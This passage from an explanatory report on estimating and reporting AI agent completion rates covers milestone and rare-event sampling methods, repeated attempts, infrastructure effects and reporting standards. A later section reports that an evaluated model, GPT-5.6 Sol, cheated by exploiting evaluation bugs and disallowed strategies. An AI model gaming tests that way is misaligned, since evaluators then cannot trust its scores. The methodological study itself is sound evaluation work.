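where $i_j$ is the position of the option chosen at step $j$. If the expert picks the first option, then the third, then the second, the help costs $1 + 3.58 + 2.58 = 7.17$ bits. The estimate is $\frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{12} \times \frac{1}{6} = \frac{1}{144}$, or 0.7%.

The factors $1/(i(i+1))$ sum to one over all positions, so they form a probability distribution, but they depend only on the position of the chosen action and not on how often the agent would have made progress on its own. On a step where nearly every option works, the factor should be close to one, but it is at most one half. Ten such steps therefore give an estimate of at most $1/1024$, even for an agent that always completes them.

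Højmark and colleagues explain the error in terms of importance sampling, a method that draws samples from a distribution where the event is common and then weights them to correct for the change. If an outcome $x$ has probability $p(x)$ under the original distribution and $q(x)$ under the new one, the correct weight is $p(x)/q(x)$. The expert's choices serve as the new distribution, but the weight $1/(i(i+1))$ is not this ratio and can be too high. For example, the most probable of many possible actions may have a probability of only 1%, yet it gets a weight of one half.

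When the other methods failed, Phuong and colleagues estimated the model's chance of completing the task by multiplying the probabilities it assigned to each token of the actions in a human-written solution. This counts only one of the many ways to solve the task, so the estimate can be many orders of magnitude too low.

### A test against measured completion rates

To check these estimates, Højmark and colleagues used ten tasks on which agents succeed often enough to measure their success rate directly. The agents ran on GPT-4o or, for easier tasks, GPT-3.5-turbo. They wrote programs, searched folders and solved maths and logic problems, many of them adapted from the GAIA benchmark. Each task got 100 full runs and 100 samples per milestone. Samples for each later milestone started from the agents' own successful attempts at the previous one.

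The researchers graded the full runs in two ways. One required correct answers to every milestone in the prescribed order, as the method assumes. The other looked only at the final answer. These are the results for six of the tasks:

| Task | Full runs, milestones in order | Full runs, final answer only | Milestone estimate (97.5% upper limit) | Expert best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 1% | 3% | 0.1% (0.3%) | 0.8% |
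| Marathon to the Moon | 20% | 25% | 17.6% (23.2%) | 0.0% |
| Puzzles hidden in folders | 46% | 79% | 39.2% (47.7%) | 0.4% |
| Volumes of freon | 58% | 91% | 55.6% (64.9%) | 0.2% |
| Collatz sequence | 72% | 76% | 66.6% (75.3%) | 13.8% |
| Repeated doubling | 96% | 96% | 95.2% (96.6%) | 0.4% |

When the grading enforced the order, the measured rate fell outside the 97.5% interval for only one of the ten tasks, in which the agent had to modify a program twice. This is weak evidence against the method, because the measured rate of 1% comes from a single success in 100 runs. If the true rate were 0.3%, the upper limit of the interval, 100 runs would still have a 26% chance of producing at least one success.

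When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten rates were above the interval and the other three were inside it. The marathon and Collatz misses could be chance, because they are less than two points above their limits and a rate measured from 100 runs has a standard error of about four points. But the freon and folder results are 26 and 31 points above their limits, which is too far for chance to explain. All ten milestone estimates were also below the measured rates. If overestimates and underestimates were equally likely, that would happen by chance only about once in a thousand times.

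The method underestimates the completion rate because it ignores every route to the goal except the expected sequence of subtasks. Some agents finish subtasks in a different order or skip one by guessing its result. In the marathon task, the evaluators expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but one model worked in marathons per hour. Højmark and colleagues chose tasks with a strict sequence, so they expect the bias to be worse in realistic work. An agent debugging a large program, for example, can often fix the faults in any order.

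Expert best-of-N did much worse. Its estimates were too low on all ten tasks and had little relation to the measured rates. On the doubling task, the agent almost always succeeded, but the limit of one half lowered the estimate to 0.4%, about what eight steps at one bit each would give.

Only one of the ten tasks had a completion rate below 20% under either kind of grading, so the experiment reveals the bias but hardly tests the method on the rare successes it was designed for. The bias is also a problem because it leads to underestimates, which an evaluation of dangerous capabilities should avoid. Milestones are safer as a measure of progress, since that use does not require multiplying the rates. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends them for tracking gradual improvement between models.

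### Subset simulation

Engineers have long estimated rare failures by a similar multiplication. According to *Bayesian subset simulation* (2016), subset simulation was first proposed for the reliability of structures and goes back to an older technique, importance splitting. To estimate how often a bridge would collapse, an engineer might simulate many random loads and record the stress each one causes. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes the rare failure as the last in a series of nested events, each less likely than the one before. For the bridge, these events would be stresses above rising thresholds.

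The engineer can set the first threshold so that a tenth of the samples exceed it. Each of those samples then starts a Markov chain, a sequence of random changes that produces new samples above the threshold. *Bayesian Post-Processor and other Enhancements of Subset Simulation for Estimating Failure Probabilities* (2011) describes an algorithm in which the chains produce enough samples to restore the original number, and the process repeats with a higher threshold. Six levels of one tenth each give a probability of one in a million. If the samples were independent, 1,000 per level would give a relative standard error of about 23%, and direct simulation would need about 18 million samples to match that. The samples in a chain are correlated, so the real advantage over direct simulation is smaller.

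The milestone method lacks two properties that make this work. A stress that exceeds the highest threshold also exceeds all the lower ones, but an agent can skip a milestone and still reach its goal. The Markov chains are also designed to sample from the correct distribution of states above each threshold, whereas the milestone method starts the agent from one human-written solution or from a few of its own successful attempts.

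The state from which a stage starts can greatly change the estimate. In the task that required modifying a program twice, the agent passed the first milestone in only seven of 100 runs, and its solutions were poor. Starting the second stage from those solutions gave the completion estimate of 0.1%. Starting from a human-written solution raised the estimate to 4.3%, which implies that the agent then passed the second stage about 55% of the time. The measured completion rate was 1%.

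### Later rare-event methods

Højmark and colleagues suggested taking better methods from the rare-event sampling literature, in particular weighted ensemble sampling. Liu, Didier and colleagues have since tested this method on single responses from language models in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

The method generates many responses at once and pauses at intervals to shift computation towards the promising ones. Suppose it starts 100 responses, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, four look promising and 96 don't. The program randomly copies responses within the promising group until it has 50, and randomly reduces the other group to 50. It keeps each group's total weight the same, so the promising copies each have a weight of $0.04/50 = 0.0008$. If ten of them produce the event and no other response does, the estimate is $10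 \times 0.0008 = 0.8\%$.

This estimate is unbiased however the program groups the responses. A poor guess about which responses are promising makes the estimate less precise but, unlike fixed milestones, doesn't rule out other routes to the event.

The weighted ensemble improved precision only modestly. In one experiment, Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small story-writing model produces a toxic story from an innocent opening. Direct sampling of about a million stories gave a rate of $1.24 \times 10^{-5}$. One of the better versions of the weighted ensemble grouped stories first by the model's internal activity and later by a toxicity score. Its estimates averaged $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$ over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, with a standard deviation of $2.07 \times 10^{-5}$, larger than the rate itself. The close match between the average and the direct estimate is partly luck, because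 the direct estimate rests on only 13 toxic stories. Direct sampling would have needed about twice as many samples for the same precision as this version. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less efficient than direct sampling.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, report much larger gains from importance sampling. They adjust a model's weights to make the event more common, then weight each sample by $p(x)/q(x)$, the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the adjusted one. They tested the method on more than 300 events in text from GPT-2 Small and a Gemma-2 model, with probabilities down to one in a billion. For events that depended on certain tokens appearing and had probabilities below $10^{-7}$, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the compute used for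 training. Still, with 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for such events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16.

Yang and colleagues cite agents as the reason for their work, but agent runs are much longer than these texts. The correction multiplies one ratio per token, so small differences compound. If the adjusted model made each token 1% more likely, the combined ratio after 10,000 tokens would be about $10^{43}$. A LessWrong post, *predicting rare llm failures with 30 fewer rollouts*, proposes limiting the ratio at each token. But even a limit of 2 allows an event to become up to $2^{100}$ times as likely over 100 tokens, so the post also suggests a limit for the whole run.

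Other researchers have adapted methods closer to subset simulation. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) builds on adaptive multilevel splitting, which sets each new threshold from the scores of the current samples. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) present a general framework that uses a score to guide a Markov chain, both to generate rare outputs and to estimate their probability. Yang and colleagues report that, in their comparison, this approach found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

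These score-based methods need a score that rises as the event gets closer. The ideal score is the probability of eventual success from the current state, but at the start of the run this is what the evaluator wants to estimate. Training a model to predict it requires successful runs, which the evaluator lacks. For agents, subtask rewards are an obvious substitute, though they can stay flat until one late correction makes many checks pass. A weighted ensemble would also have to copy the agent's environment at each pause, which is feasible for files in a simulated computer but not for a live website.

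### From one run to many

If a task only needs to be completed once, an agent can keep trying, and at a 2% completion rate, 50 independent attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success. But attempts often share causes of success or failure. If an agent succeeds 20% of the time with one version of a software library and never with any other, and a tenth of computers have that version, the average completion rate is still 2%. Yet 50 attempts on one randomly chosen computer succeed at least once only about 10% of the time, because they all fail on the other nine-tenths of computers. If the agent instead always succeeded on 2% of computers and always failed on the rest, the chance of success on a randomly chosen computer would stay at 2% however many attempts it made.

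Repeating an attempt therefore helps less when the cause of failure stays the same, and varying the conditions helps more. In the extreme case, 50 attempts on 50 different computers would again have a 64% chance of at least one success. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* finds a similar concentration in language-model errors, where a small subset of inputs causes most of the failures.

Shared causes also make a test with no successes less reassuring. An evaluator who tests only on a computer with the wrong library will see no successes in any number of runs, even though a user with the right library would be almost certain to succeed within 50 attempts.

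Keeping files or notes from a failed attempt may also make an agent more likely to succeed on the next one, which can raise the overall probability above 64%.

### What a failed attempt erases

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study how the risk from repeated attempts depends on how much progress survives a failure. In their model, an agent must pass $k$ milestones in order and may make $B$ attempts in total, each at a single milestone. Suppose every milestone has the same small success probability $p$.

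If each failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs $k$ successes in a row. A given series of $k$ attempts all succeed with probability $p^k$, and such a series can end at $B-k+1$ different points. The probability of completing the task is therefore at most

$$(B-k+1)\,p^k \approx Bp^k$$

If the agent keeps all its progress, the $k$ successes can come at any time, with failures in between. There are $\binom{B}{k}$ ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the probability is at most

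$$\binom{B}{k} p^k \approx \frac{(Bp)^k}{k!}$$

Both approximations hold when $B$ is large and completion is still unlikely. With four milestones, a success probability of 0.1% per attempt and 100 attempts, the risk is about one in ten billion if failures erase all progress and four in a million if they erase none. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk in the first case and multiplies it by about 16 in the second.

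Some tasks save progress only at certain milestones. If progress is saved after the second of four milestones, the agent needs two successes in a row, twice, and the probability of completing the task is about $(Bp^2)^2/2$. In the same example, that is five in a billion.

When something goes wrong on a long computer task, an agent may lose nearly all of its work or very little. A failed patch within a run usually leaves the rest of the work intact. A timeout loses everything if the next run starts from scratch, but very little if the next run starts from files saved at the cutoff.

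Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the model to the "Implement paper" results, with ten failures at each of four milestones. They calculate how many attempts an agent can make while the risk of completing the task stays below 1%, with 97.5% confidence. The forty failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 8.8% at every milestone, since $(1-0.088)^{40} \approx 2.5\%$. At that rate, the probability of four successes in a row is $0.0881^4$, or about one in 16,600. If failures erase all progress, the formula $(B-3)\,p^4$ stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts.

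A more exact calculation by computer raises this to 185. The simple formula is too cautious because it counts a possible winning series from every attempt, but a series can start only when the agent is at the beginning of the task. If the agent keeps all its progress, the same forty failures cover only ten attempts.

The number of attempts covered also depends heavily on the design of the test. This table changes one condition at a time and uses the simple formula for the case where failures erase everything:

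| Condition changed | Attempts covered, all progress lost | Attempts covered, no progress lost |
|---|---|---|
| None (4 milestones, 10 failures each, 1% risk) | 169 | 10 |
| 5 failures per milestone | 15 | 6 |
| 20 failures per milestone | 2,427 | 19 |
| 3 milestones | 8 | 4 |
| 6 milestones | 222,455 | 31 |
| 10% risk | 1,663 | 20 |

Going from four milestones to six takes only 20 more failed tests, but it raises the number of attempts covered from 169 to over 222,000 if agents lose their progress when they fail. If they keep it, the number only triples. Success in a large campaign is therefore very hard to rule out when agents can save their work. To keep the risk of an agent completing a four-milestone task below one in 10,000 over a million attempts, an evaluator would need about 1,200 failed tests if progress is lost and 16 million if it is kept.

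### Prepared states and the agent's own states

These limits hold only if the evaluator fixes the number of tests before seeing the results. The agent must also pass every milestone in order, with no shortcuts or alternative routes, and a failure must erase as much progress as the model assumes. Højmark and colleagues found that agents often take shortcuts or alternative routes, even on tasks chosen to be sequential.

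The most demanding condition is that, whatever has happened so far, the agent's chance of passing the next milestone is no higher than in the evaluator's test. This may not hold if the agent learns from its failures. It also may not hold if a hidden factor affects several milestones, even if the average success rates in the test are correct. Suppose this factor is favourable 10% of the time, and the agent passes every milestone when it is and none when it isn't. In tests from fresh starts, the agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives one in 10,000, but the agent completes the task 10% of the time.

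The tests also start from states that the evaluator prepared, whereas a real agent continues from whatever it has produced itself. Applying the test results to real runs therefore relies on what Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues call the transport assumption, which they note the tests do not check. A tidy human-written starting point may make the next stage easier than in a real run, in which case the calculated limit on the agent's risk is too cautious. But it may also lack something useful that the agent would have made or learned along the way, such as notes on which approaches had failed. The agent then does better in a real run than in the tests, and the limit can be too low. An evaluator can look for this problem by also testing the next stage from states saved from agents' full runs, but no such states exist for a stage that no agent has reached.

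## What a report of completion rates should state

A completion rate can mislead readers even if the grader made no mistakes. The percentage for a set of runs depends on what counts as success, and runs under very different conditions can produce the same percentage. Stating each item in this table prevents a particular error.

| Item to report | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Completions as a count, over all started runs | Raising the rate by leaving out runs that failed |
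| Separate counts of timeouts, early exits, harness errors and excluded runs | Mistaking a short limit or faulty software for a lack of ability |
| Budget, hardware, scaffold and whether the agent knew its limit | Crediting the model with the effects of its conditions |
| Number of tasks, and runs per task | Treating repeated runs as new tasks |
| Interval, with its method and target | Reading a handful of successes as a precise rate, or applying a result for these tasks to all similar ones |
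| Completion threshold and treatment of cheating, fixed before the runs | Picking the definition that gives the preferred result |
| Completion rate at several budgets | Taking one point on a rising curve for the most the agent can do |

### Entries for two models on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench

Grok 4.5 has the highest completion rate in the October results of Li and colleagues. A full entry for it would be:

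> Grok 4.5 completed 13 of 46 tasks (28.3%), with one run per task. The 95% Wilson interval is 17% to 43%, which applies to similar tasks if these 46 are a fair sample of them. A run counted as complete if it earned at least 0.95 of full reward. Runs used the Terminus 2 scaffold, had a 90-minute limit, and on average took 74.9 minutes and cost $10.95. There are no reliable figures for how the 33 incomplete runs ended. The evaluators do not state the hardware, whether the agent knew its time limit, whether they repeated any runs, or how the model performed under other time limits.

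The last two sentences are worth including because a reader might otherwise assume that most of the 33 runs timed out, as the other models' runs did. The breakdown of how runs ended seems to predate Grok 4.5's runs.

With full reward as the threshold, the result becomes:

> Grok 4.5 earned full reward on 9 of 46 tasks (19.6%; 95% Wilson interval 11% to 33%), under the same conditions.

Four of the 13 completed runs therefore fell slightly short. Li and colleagues publish both rates and a third for a threshold of 0.9, so readers can choose the one that fits their purpose.

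Kimi K2.6 completed nothing, and its entry needs more careful wording:

> Kimi K2.6 completed none of 46 tasks, with one run per task, a 90-minute limit and a completion threshold of 0.95 of full reward. Its best run scored 0.94. If the tasks are a fair sample, this result is compatible with a completion rate of up to 6.3% on similar tasks (one-sided 95% exact limit).

"Kimi K2.6 cannot complete these tasks" is a much stronger claim than a report of zero completions, because it covers every task and any number of attempts. One failed run is very weak evidence that an agent cannot complete a task, since an agent that succeeds 90% of the time still fails one run in ten. The count of zero also depends on the reward threshold for completion. At a threshold of 0.9, the model would have one or two completions, depending on whether its second-best reward, reported as 0.90, was rounded up.

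### Counting runs and their endings

*PaperBenchX* (2026), in which agents reproduce published research, uses the same 93 tasks as the denominator for all ten agent configurations. Its records distinguish infrastructure failures from an agent's failure to submit something that runs. The developers leave missing measurements, such as running time, blank instead of estimating them. AISI's denominator, by contrast, was "every completed run", which excluded one of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on Zero Energy.

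A report should put how a run ended and whether it succeeded in separate columns, because a run can time out and still pass. A public log on Harbor, the software that runs Terminal-Bench, lists five attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at one task. The average score is 0.60, and three attempts ended in errors, with a timeout as the listed type. Terminal-Bench scores each attempt as pass or fail, so three attempts passed, and at least one of those must also have ended in an error. Subtracting the timeouts from the total would give two completions instead of three.

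Percentages without counts can also hide how many runs there were. *Odysseys* has 200 tasks and reports that the small model Qwen-3.5-4B got a perfect score on 10.7% of them, but no whole number of tasks out of 200 rounds to 10.7%. The figure matches 21 of 197, if three runs are missing, and 64 of 600, if the developers ran each task three times. The model's score from another grader, 18.3%, fits both explanations too, so a reader can't tell which sample size to use when calculating a confidence interval.

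A report should also give the date of its completion rates, because evaluators change tasks and new models can shift an average, as they apparently did on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench between July and October.

### Hardware and server load

Some runs fail because the computer running them has too little memory. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes an experiment with one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, using the same scaffold and tasks throughout. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic tried six settings, from strict enforcement of these amounts to no cap.

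With strictly enforced resource limits, 5.8% of runs failed because of infrastructure errors, often because the system killed a run after a brief jump in memory use. Tripling the recommended resources cut these errors to 2.1% but barely changed the success rate (p = 0.40). Most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap entirely reduced errors by another 1.6 percentage points but raised the success rate by almost four points. Agents could now use approaches that needed more memory, such as installing large software packages before writing any code. Overall, the success rate was six points higher with no cap than under strict enforcement (p < 0.01).

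Extra resources at first prevent accidental crashes, but beyond some point they make the tasks easier. Anthropic recommends that evaluators specify both the guaranteed resources and the level at which the system kills a run, and set the two so that scores at either level differ by no more than chance would produce. It also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below three points when the configurations are undocumented or don't match.

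On a set of 46 tasks, three percentage points is little more than one task, so chance is the bigger problem. But repeating runs on the same undersized machine doesn't remove the machine's effect. It is unclear how large that effect would be for agents that complete only a few per cent of their tasks, for which six points could more than double the rate.

The evidence that server load changes timeout rates is weaker. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its models responded more slowly when traffic was heavy, but it did not measure the effect. The mechanism is plausible, because if responses take 10% longer, an agent that spends nearly all its time waiting for the model does in 90 minutes what it would normally do in about 82. Anthropic suggests running public evaluations at several times and on several days.

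Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's calibration method for version 4.0 and gave every task an eight-hour limit. Its maintainers report that frontier models now rarely or never time out, though Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes does. They also repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, so the new limit may not account for all of the drop in timeouts since version 3.0.

### What the agent knew about its limit

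An agent may receive no information about its limit, the total at the start, or the remaining budget throughout. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) compares the last two in negotiations lasting four to six minutes. One group of agents receives the total time once, while the other also receives the seconds remaining at every turn. If agents could keep track of time themselves, the extra information would make little difference. Another condition repeats the total at every turn to test whether a reminder alone changes the result.

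A report should state what the agent could see of its time and budgets, and whether anyone prompted it to continue after it stopped. Even full information doesn't ensure that agents use their time well. *AgentTime* (2026), which tests whether agents can estimate and control their own running time, notes that they keep failing even with timestamps. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents could check their token budget, computing budget and clock at any moment, but still left most of their money for model calls unspent.

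### When the definition of success matters more than chance

The completion rate on Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench depends heavily on the reward threshold for counting a run as complete. Of the 782 runs, 25 earned full reward (3.2%), 50 earned at least 0.95 (6.4%) and 118 earned at least 0.85 (15.1%). The 95% Wilson interval for the 6.4% rate is about 5% to 8%, which excludes both other rates. An evaluator who chose the threshold after seeing the results could report almost five times as many completions as one who required full reward.

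In BABA-Bench, the definition of completion changes the ranking. Vasudevan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 reached all the required outcomes in 81.6% of runs and Grok 4.6 in 66.0%, but both models score 52.5% when a run must also follow the rules.

Evaluators also have to decide which version of the work to grade. In *SciExam for ENSO* (2026), where agents build climate models, the developers tell agents in the prompt that their best saved version counts, but use the last one in the main comparison. They do this because finding the best version requires the hidden grader, which the agent doesn't have. They point out that this choice can only lower scores, but it may lower some agents' scores more than others', because an agent that believes its best version is safe has less reason to protect its last one.

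METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows the largest effect. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task disallows. On METR's standard agent scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model before it. The estimate of its 50% time horizon depends on how METR scores those runs:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
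|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

Counting the cheating runs as successes makes the estimate about 24 times as high as counting them as failures. The interval around the 11.3-hour estimate covers only an eightfold range, so a reader who saw only those figures couldn't tell how much depended on the scoring rule. Discarding the runs leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, so it isn't a neutral compromise. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its judgment that the model was not far beyond others partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had the right to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review changed none of its conclusions.

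The same choice affects a plain completion rate. Suppose an agent makes 100 runs, completes six honestly and passes ten by cheating. Its completion rate is 6% if the ten count as failures, 6.7% if the evaluator discards them and 16% if they count as successes. The evaluator should choose the rule for the main rate before the runs and publish the number of cheating runs, so that readers can calculate the other two rates. METR believes that the prompt and the wording of a task can also affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to publish the prompt and the task wording.

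### What four evaluations publish

This table compares the setups and main results of four evaluations. A dash marks an item that they do not give.

| Item | Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench | BABA-Bench | *OSWORLD 2.0* | *Odysseys* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completions as a count | yes | for all models together | – | for one model |
| How unfinished runs ended | yes, apparently for only 15 of 17 models | yes | – | share at the limit, for some models |
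| Runs with technical faults | count as failures | repeated | – | – |
| Limits tested | 90 minutes | 150 actions | 150, 300 and 500 steps | 100 and 200 steps |
| Agent sees its limit | – | yes | – | – |
| Runs per task | 1 | 3 | 1 | unclear |
| Interval | – | bootstrap over cases | – | – |
| Completion threshold | 0.9, 0.95 and 1.0 | all outcomes, with and without the rules | strict completion | every requirement |

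All four evaluations state their limits and thresholds and give either partial credit or a second success measure. What they omit is mostly statistical detail and what happened to unfinished runs. Four evaluations are too few to establish what is usual, but all four are recent and detailed, so carelessness alone probably doesn't explain the omissions.

Intervals can change how readers interpret a leaderboard. In BABA-Bench, the typical interval is 22 percentage points wide, and the best model is not significantly better than the next five, so Vasudevan and colleagues decline to rank the top models. Repeated runs also show differences in consistency that can't be seen in the average. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 tie at 52.5%, but Grok 4.6 passed all three runs on 38.3% of cases, compared with 27.7% for Claude Opus 5.

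### Published standards

Several organisations and researchers have proposed standards, though the most official ones are voluntary or only partly cover agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide to evaluating language models and agent systems, with comments open until 31 March 2026. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes the guide's three stages as choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document in July. The document excludes agent evaluations because agents raise further questions about reliability and scaffolds, and it refers readers to NIST and METR instead.

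The checklist in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) has 13 items on reporting, including statistical significance, guidance on interpretation and comparison with baselines. *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recommends fixed resource limits, a success criterion set in advance, and enough repeated runs to reach a chosen precision.

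The minimum standard in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) is the closest match to the table at the start of this section. It includes the exact model, the scaffold, the number of repeats, the cost and how often people intervened. It also separates tasks that an agent attempted, technically completed, completed within the rules, and completed according to an outside check. But it doesn't include how unfinished runs ended, which is essential when most runs time out.

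### What fuller reporting costs

Most of these items take almost no work to report because the software already records them. The Harbor log lists attempts, errors, tokens and cost for each task. Adding an interval takes a few seconds. Only the repeated runs and the separate runs at several budgets are expensive.

The cost of repeated runs varies greatly between evaluations. On BABA-Bench, three runs of every case cost between $28 and $770 per model, so a single run would save little. On OSWORLD 2.0, the best configuration costs about $72 per task, or about $7,800 to run all 108 tasks once and over $23,000 to run them three times.

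Four more runs of Grok 4.5 on each Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench task would cost about $2,000. If 60% of the variance comes from differences between tasks, the standard error for these 46 tasks would fall from 4.2 to 1.9 percentage points, but for similar tasks in general it would fall only from 6.6 to 5.5. The extra runs are therefore good value for someone choosing a model for this exact work, but not for someone asking about long tasks in general.

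The same trade-off is sharper for long runs. At Help Net Security's median cost, twelve more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy would cost about $2,000. If all succeeded, the exact lower confidence limit on its success rate would rise from 73.5% to 85.8%. That wouldn't change the conclusion that the model can solve the network, so the money might be better spent on a second network. Reporting how many times GPT-5.6 Sol failed would add no cost.

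An evaluator who can afford only one run per task can make that run more useful by saving the logs and final files. Terminal-Bench now numbers its versions according to what a change requires. If the maintainers correct a grader, existing runs only need new grades, but if they change a time limit, agents have to run again. Its maintainers also report spending over $300,000 on computing to select a compact set of 82 tasks from many benchmarks, so avoiding reruns can save a lot of money. If evaluators can test only one limit, a generous one is usually better, because they can use long runs to roughly estimate results at lower limits, but not the reverse.
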